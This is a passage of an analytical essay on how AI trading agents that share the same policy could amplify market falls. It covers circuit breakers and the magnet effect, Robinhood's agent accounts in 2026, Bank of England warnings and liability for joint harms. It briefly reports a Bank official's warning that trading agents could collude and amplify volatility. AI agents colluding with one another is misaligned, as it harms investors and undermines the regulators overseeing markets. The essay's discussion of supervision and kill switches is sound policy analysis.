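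Earlier experience was less encouraging. On 27 October 1997 trading stopped when the Dow was down 350 points. When it resumed half an hour later, the Dow fell another 200 points in about 25 minutes, which ended trading for the day. The exchanges had set the thresholds in points, and share prices had risen so much that a 350-point fall was only 4.5 percent. In 1988, the 250-point threshold had been equivalent to a fall of nearly 12 percent.

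Pauses in single shares can also stop arbitrageurs, the traders who keep related prices in line. On 24 August 2015 there were 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets that trade like a share. An arbitrageur who buys an underpriced fund and sells the shares inside it has to be able to trade both. With so many pauses, some funds fell far below the value of what they held. Arbitrageurs had withdrawn in October 1987 for much the same reason.

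China had the worst experience with circuit breakers. From January 2016, a 5 percent fall in the CSI 300 index of large Chinese companies halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day. The index triggered both halts on the first trading day, 4 January. On 7 January it fell 5 percent within a quarter of an hour, then reached 7 percent a minute or two after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening, after four trading days.

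It blamed what economists call the magnet effect. An investor who is willing to wait may sell at once if he thinks he will soon be unable to sell, so selling can speed up as prices approach a limit and push them to it. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994. In a later model by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, investors who have borrowed to buy shares must reduce their debts before a halt, because they cannot trade during it. In the model, the breaker lowers prices, makes them more volatile near the limit, and makes them more likely to reach it.

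China's case is not a clean test of the theory, because the currency was falling and a ban on sales by large shareholders was due to expire on 8 January, which gave other investors a separate reason to sell first. But the design still encouraged a rush to sell, because the threshold for closing the market for the day was only two percentage points beyond the threshold for a short pause, and the market often moved that much. The American thresholds are six and seven points apart.

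AI agents could strengthen the magnet effect, because the prospect of a halt is another input they share. The level that triggers a circuit breaker is public, so every copy of a model can predict that the others will try to sell before trading stops.

### What a supervisor would have to see

A circuit breaker responds after prices have fallen. To estimate the feedback beforehand, a supervisor would need to know how many agents run the same policy, how much money they control, and at what prices they act.

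The last of these is easy to overlook. In the earlier $3 trillion market, selling 1 percent of all shares lowers prices by 10 percent. Funds with $40 billion sell 2.5 percent of their holdings for each 1 percent fall, and other funds, with $20 billion, sell everything once the market is down 7 percent. Until the second group sells, the feedback gain is 0.33, so news that would lower prices by 4 percent on its own lowers them by 6 percent. News that would lower prices by 5 percent on its own lowers them by 7.5 percent, which causes the second group to sell. Those sales, and the first group's reaction to them, lower prices by another 10 percentage points. The total fall is 17.5 percent, but a supervisor who knew only how the market responds to small falls would expect 7.5 percent.

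Congress had one figure of this kind before the 1987 crash, Leland's estimate of how much portfolio insurers might have to sell. It lacked a reliable estimate of how far those sales would move prices, and the insurers could not have supplied one in any report.

With AI agents, even the selling levels are uncertain, because nobody has written them down. A supervisor would have to ask developers to measure them, as Wang and Saxena did. It would also have to decide which agents count as running the same policy. A model's name is a poor guide, since Luna's reaction to falling prices depended on its instructions. Names were a poor guide in the 1980s too, when several vendors sold nearly the same method under different ones. Grouping agents by how they respond to a fall in prices would work better in both cases.

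### Four ways to find out or slow down

Position reporting, in which large traders tell a regulator what they hold, already exists. Since 2011 the SEC has required anyone who trades at least $20 million of shares in a day to register, so that it can trace their orders. Such reports identify the traders big enough to matter but not what they intend to do, so a fund that will sell a quarter of its shares after a 10 percent fall files the same report as one that will hold. Traders also worry that a leak would let rivals exploit their positions. For AI agents run by private investors, the threshold is the bigger problem, because a regulator can't see that 100,000 small accounts are acting as one if each reports separately or is too small to have to report.

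Pre-announcement is better at revealing intentions. Grossman's published order totals would have shown the second group in the example above. The main drawback is that others may sell first. An AI agent would also have to commit to its announced orders, because the published total may be wrong by a large amount if the agent can still decide differently when the price reaches its trigger level. But by committing, it gives up the judgement that its user wanted from it.

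Staggered execution gives buyers time to arrive without revealing anything about the orders. If buyers can absorb 100 units an hour and 1,000 agents each want to sell one, a broker could execute the sales in random order over ten hours. The average client would wait about five hours and bear the risk of a further fall in price. American brokers have a duty to seek the best terms they reasonably can for each customer, and delaying a customer's order to help the market may be hard to reconcile with that duty. Staggering also works only if buyers arrive during the delay, and they did not for the portfolio insurers who traded a day late in October 1987.

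A register of deployed agents would show how many accounts run each model and how much money those accounts hold. The European Union has had something similar since 2018, when it began requiring trading firms to mark orders with a code for the algorithm responsible. But each firm assigns its own codes, so the codes don't show when two firms use the same algorithm. A register for AI agents would need standard names for models and a record of how each agent responds to falling prices. It would go out of date quickly and require companies to disclose some commercial secrets, and anyone running a downloaded model could stay off it.

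A register seems the most useful addition for private investors' agents, because brokers already hold much of the information. Even with a register, the supervisor would still have to guess at price impact.

### Trading agents in late 2026

The American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents in May 2026. By late September, more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for these agents, according to Robinhood (2026). It said agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account. An agent can use a tool just to look something up, so these figures don't show how many trades agents made.

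Robinhood then announced agents inside its own app for people with no technical knowledge. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the company has about 29 million customers, who would choose from a few OpenAI and Anthropic models. One model, GPT-6 Luna, is free until the end of the year, which will probably lead many customers to choose the same one. The brokers eToro and Public and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase also let customers connect agents.

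The sums are still small. In October, customers held just over $250 million in these accounts, out of nearly $400 billion on the platform, according to 金融界's transcript of Robinhood's earnings call, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is about 0.06 percent of the total, and very roughly $1,700 an account. Suppose this money were all in American shares, the market were worth $50 trillion, and every agent sold everything after a 1 percent fall. Even if selling 1 percent of the market lowered prices by 20 percent, the agents' sales would lower prices by only another 0.01 percent, a feedback gain of 0.01.

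A single thinly traded stock is more exposed, but counting accounts overstates the danger there too. The 1,500 agents that crashed the deeper of Wang and Saxena's simulated markets equal only 1 percent of Robinhood's agent accounts. But each agent held 300 shares at $100 a share, worth $45 million in total, or about 18 percent of all the money in Robinhood's agent accounts.

Robinhood keeps each agent's money in a separate account and by default asks the customer to approve every trade. These measures limit what one customer can lose. They do less to prevent many customers from selling at once, because thousands could get the same suggestion at the same moment and approve it. Customers can also turn approval off.

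#### The Bank of England's warnings

The Bank's public position changed considerably in about a year. Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* reports that in October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time. He mentioned herding as a possible danger. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that when a parliamentary committee accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened, the Bank replied that it was already running simulations.

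In her speech on 30 June, Breeden said trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She said the Bank's simulations could explore whether markets with AI agents are resilient enough, whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals, and whether markets need something like "circuit breakers or kill switches" to stop trading if faulty models cause a meltdown. She also said that having a person check every action was unlikely to be realistic.

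Seers, in the Reuters report *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, took this as a sign that the Bank now wanted AI-specific rules. Breeden herself said, more cautiously, that more sophisticated frameworks "may be needed".

Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that by November Hall was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. The Financial Policy Committee published its own assessment on 26 November, in which the Bank of England pointed to common technologies and providers as a source of deeper connections across the financial system.

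Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee also considered agents that move deposits and investments. These agents could give banks and regulators less time to react when money starts to leave, even if every agent works as intended. An agent that moves its owner's savings to a safer bank does what the owner wants, but a million agents doing the same could empty the original bank in an afternoon. The committee judged that important financial functions still made limited use of such agents, and wanted safeguards to develop as agents gain authority.

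Business Quarter reports the results of a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, the British markets regulator. In October, 46 percent of the firms that answered in full used agents that could act within set restrictions, and 2 percent used agents with broad autonomy. These figures are only a rough guide to how much authority trading agents have now, because the survey counted firms rather than money and covered far more than trading.

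#### Questions in Washington

On 23 June, Representatives Foster and Sherman and other House members sent the SEC 13 questions about AI agents at brokers (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They asked whether the SEC had required or recommended limits on funding, positions and order sizes, and whether it had studied whether agents trained on similar data might herd. They also asked when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether the SEC needed new powers from Congress.

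The members did not ask how many accounts run each model or how much money those accounts hold. They wanted answers by 31 July, and the blog elmerdata.ai had found no public reply by 13 August.

The table separates the limits that already bind traders from those that people have only suggested.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Market-wide halts and single-share price bands | In force in the United States |
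| Checks on credit and order size before a broker's orders reach an exchange | In force in the United States |
| A way for a firm to cancel all its algorithms' orders at once | In force in the European Union |
| Separate accounts and default approval of trades | Robinhood's own settings |
| Limits specifically for AI agents at American brokers | Subject of the House members' questions |
| A market-wide halt for faulty AI models | Under study at the Bank of England |

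### Who answers for a joint harm

Selling shares in a falling market is legal, and in the cases considered here each agent does what its user asked. If the combined selling causes a crash, it is hard to say who should be held responsible. Foster and Sherman point out that brokers state in their disclosures that they have no duty to supervise or audit customers' agents. Roberts considers the legal position unclear and reports that Robinhood compares an agent's suggestions to advice from the internet or a friend.

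Courts often ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. In the earlier example with 1,080 insured clients, a 1 percent fall grows to 10 percent. If any one client had been absent, it would still have grown to about 9.92 percent, so each client can truthfully say that the crash would have happened anyway.

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act alone makes no noticeable difference. That seems right for someone who knows about the other acts, but it is less convincing for a pension fund in 1987 or a private investor now, with no way to find out how many accounts follow the same policy.

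Dividing the blame by arithmetic doesn't work well either. If each of the 1,080 clients were blamed for the difference its own absence would have made, about 0.08 points, the total would be 89 points, although their selling added only 9. Equal shares would add up correctly, but they would treat a client who sold early, with little harm to the market, the same as one who sold into the worst of the panic.

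The company that supplies the policy is in a different position, because its one decision affects many accounts. Suppose one company's model ran 600 of the 1,080 accounts. Without them, the fall would have been 1.7 percent instead of 10, so the case for holding that company responsible is much stronger than the case for blaming any client. But if another company ran the remaining 480, the fall without those would have been 2 percent, and each company can say that the other could have prevented most of the damage. Each may also have been unaware that the other's agents would react in the same way.

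Regulators could avoid some of this by assigning duties in advance. They could require developers to measure and report how their agents respond to falling prices, brokers to count the accounts using each model and limit their combined orders, and a supervisor to add up the totals. A company that neglected its duty would be held responsible for that neglect, and nobody would have to work out its exact share of the crash. If everyone did their part and the market still crashed, investors holding shares would bear the losses unless the law made the companies that profit from the agents pay into a common fund.
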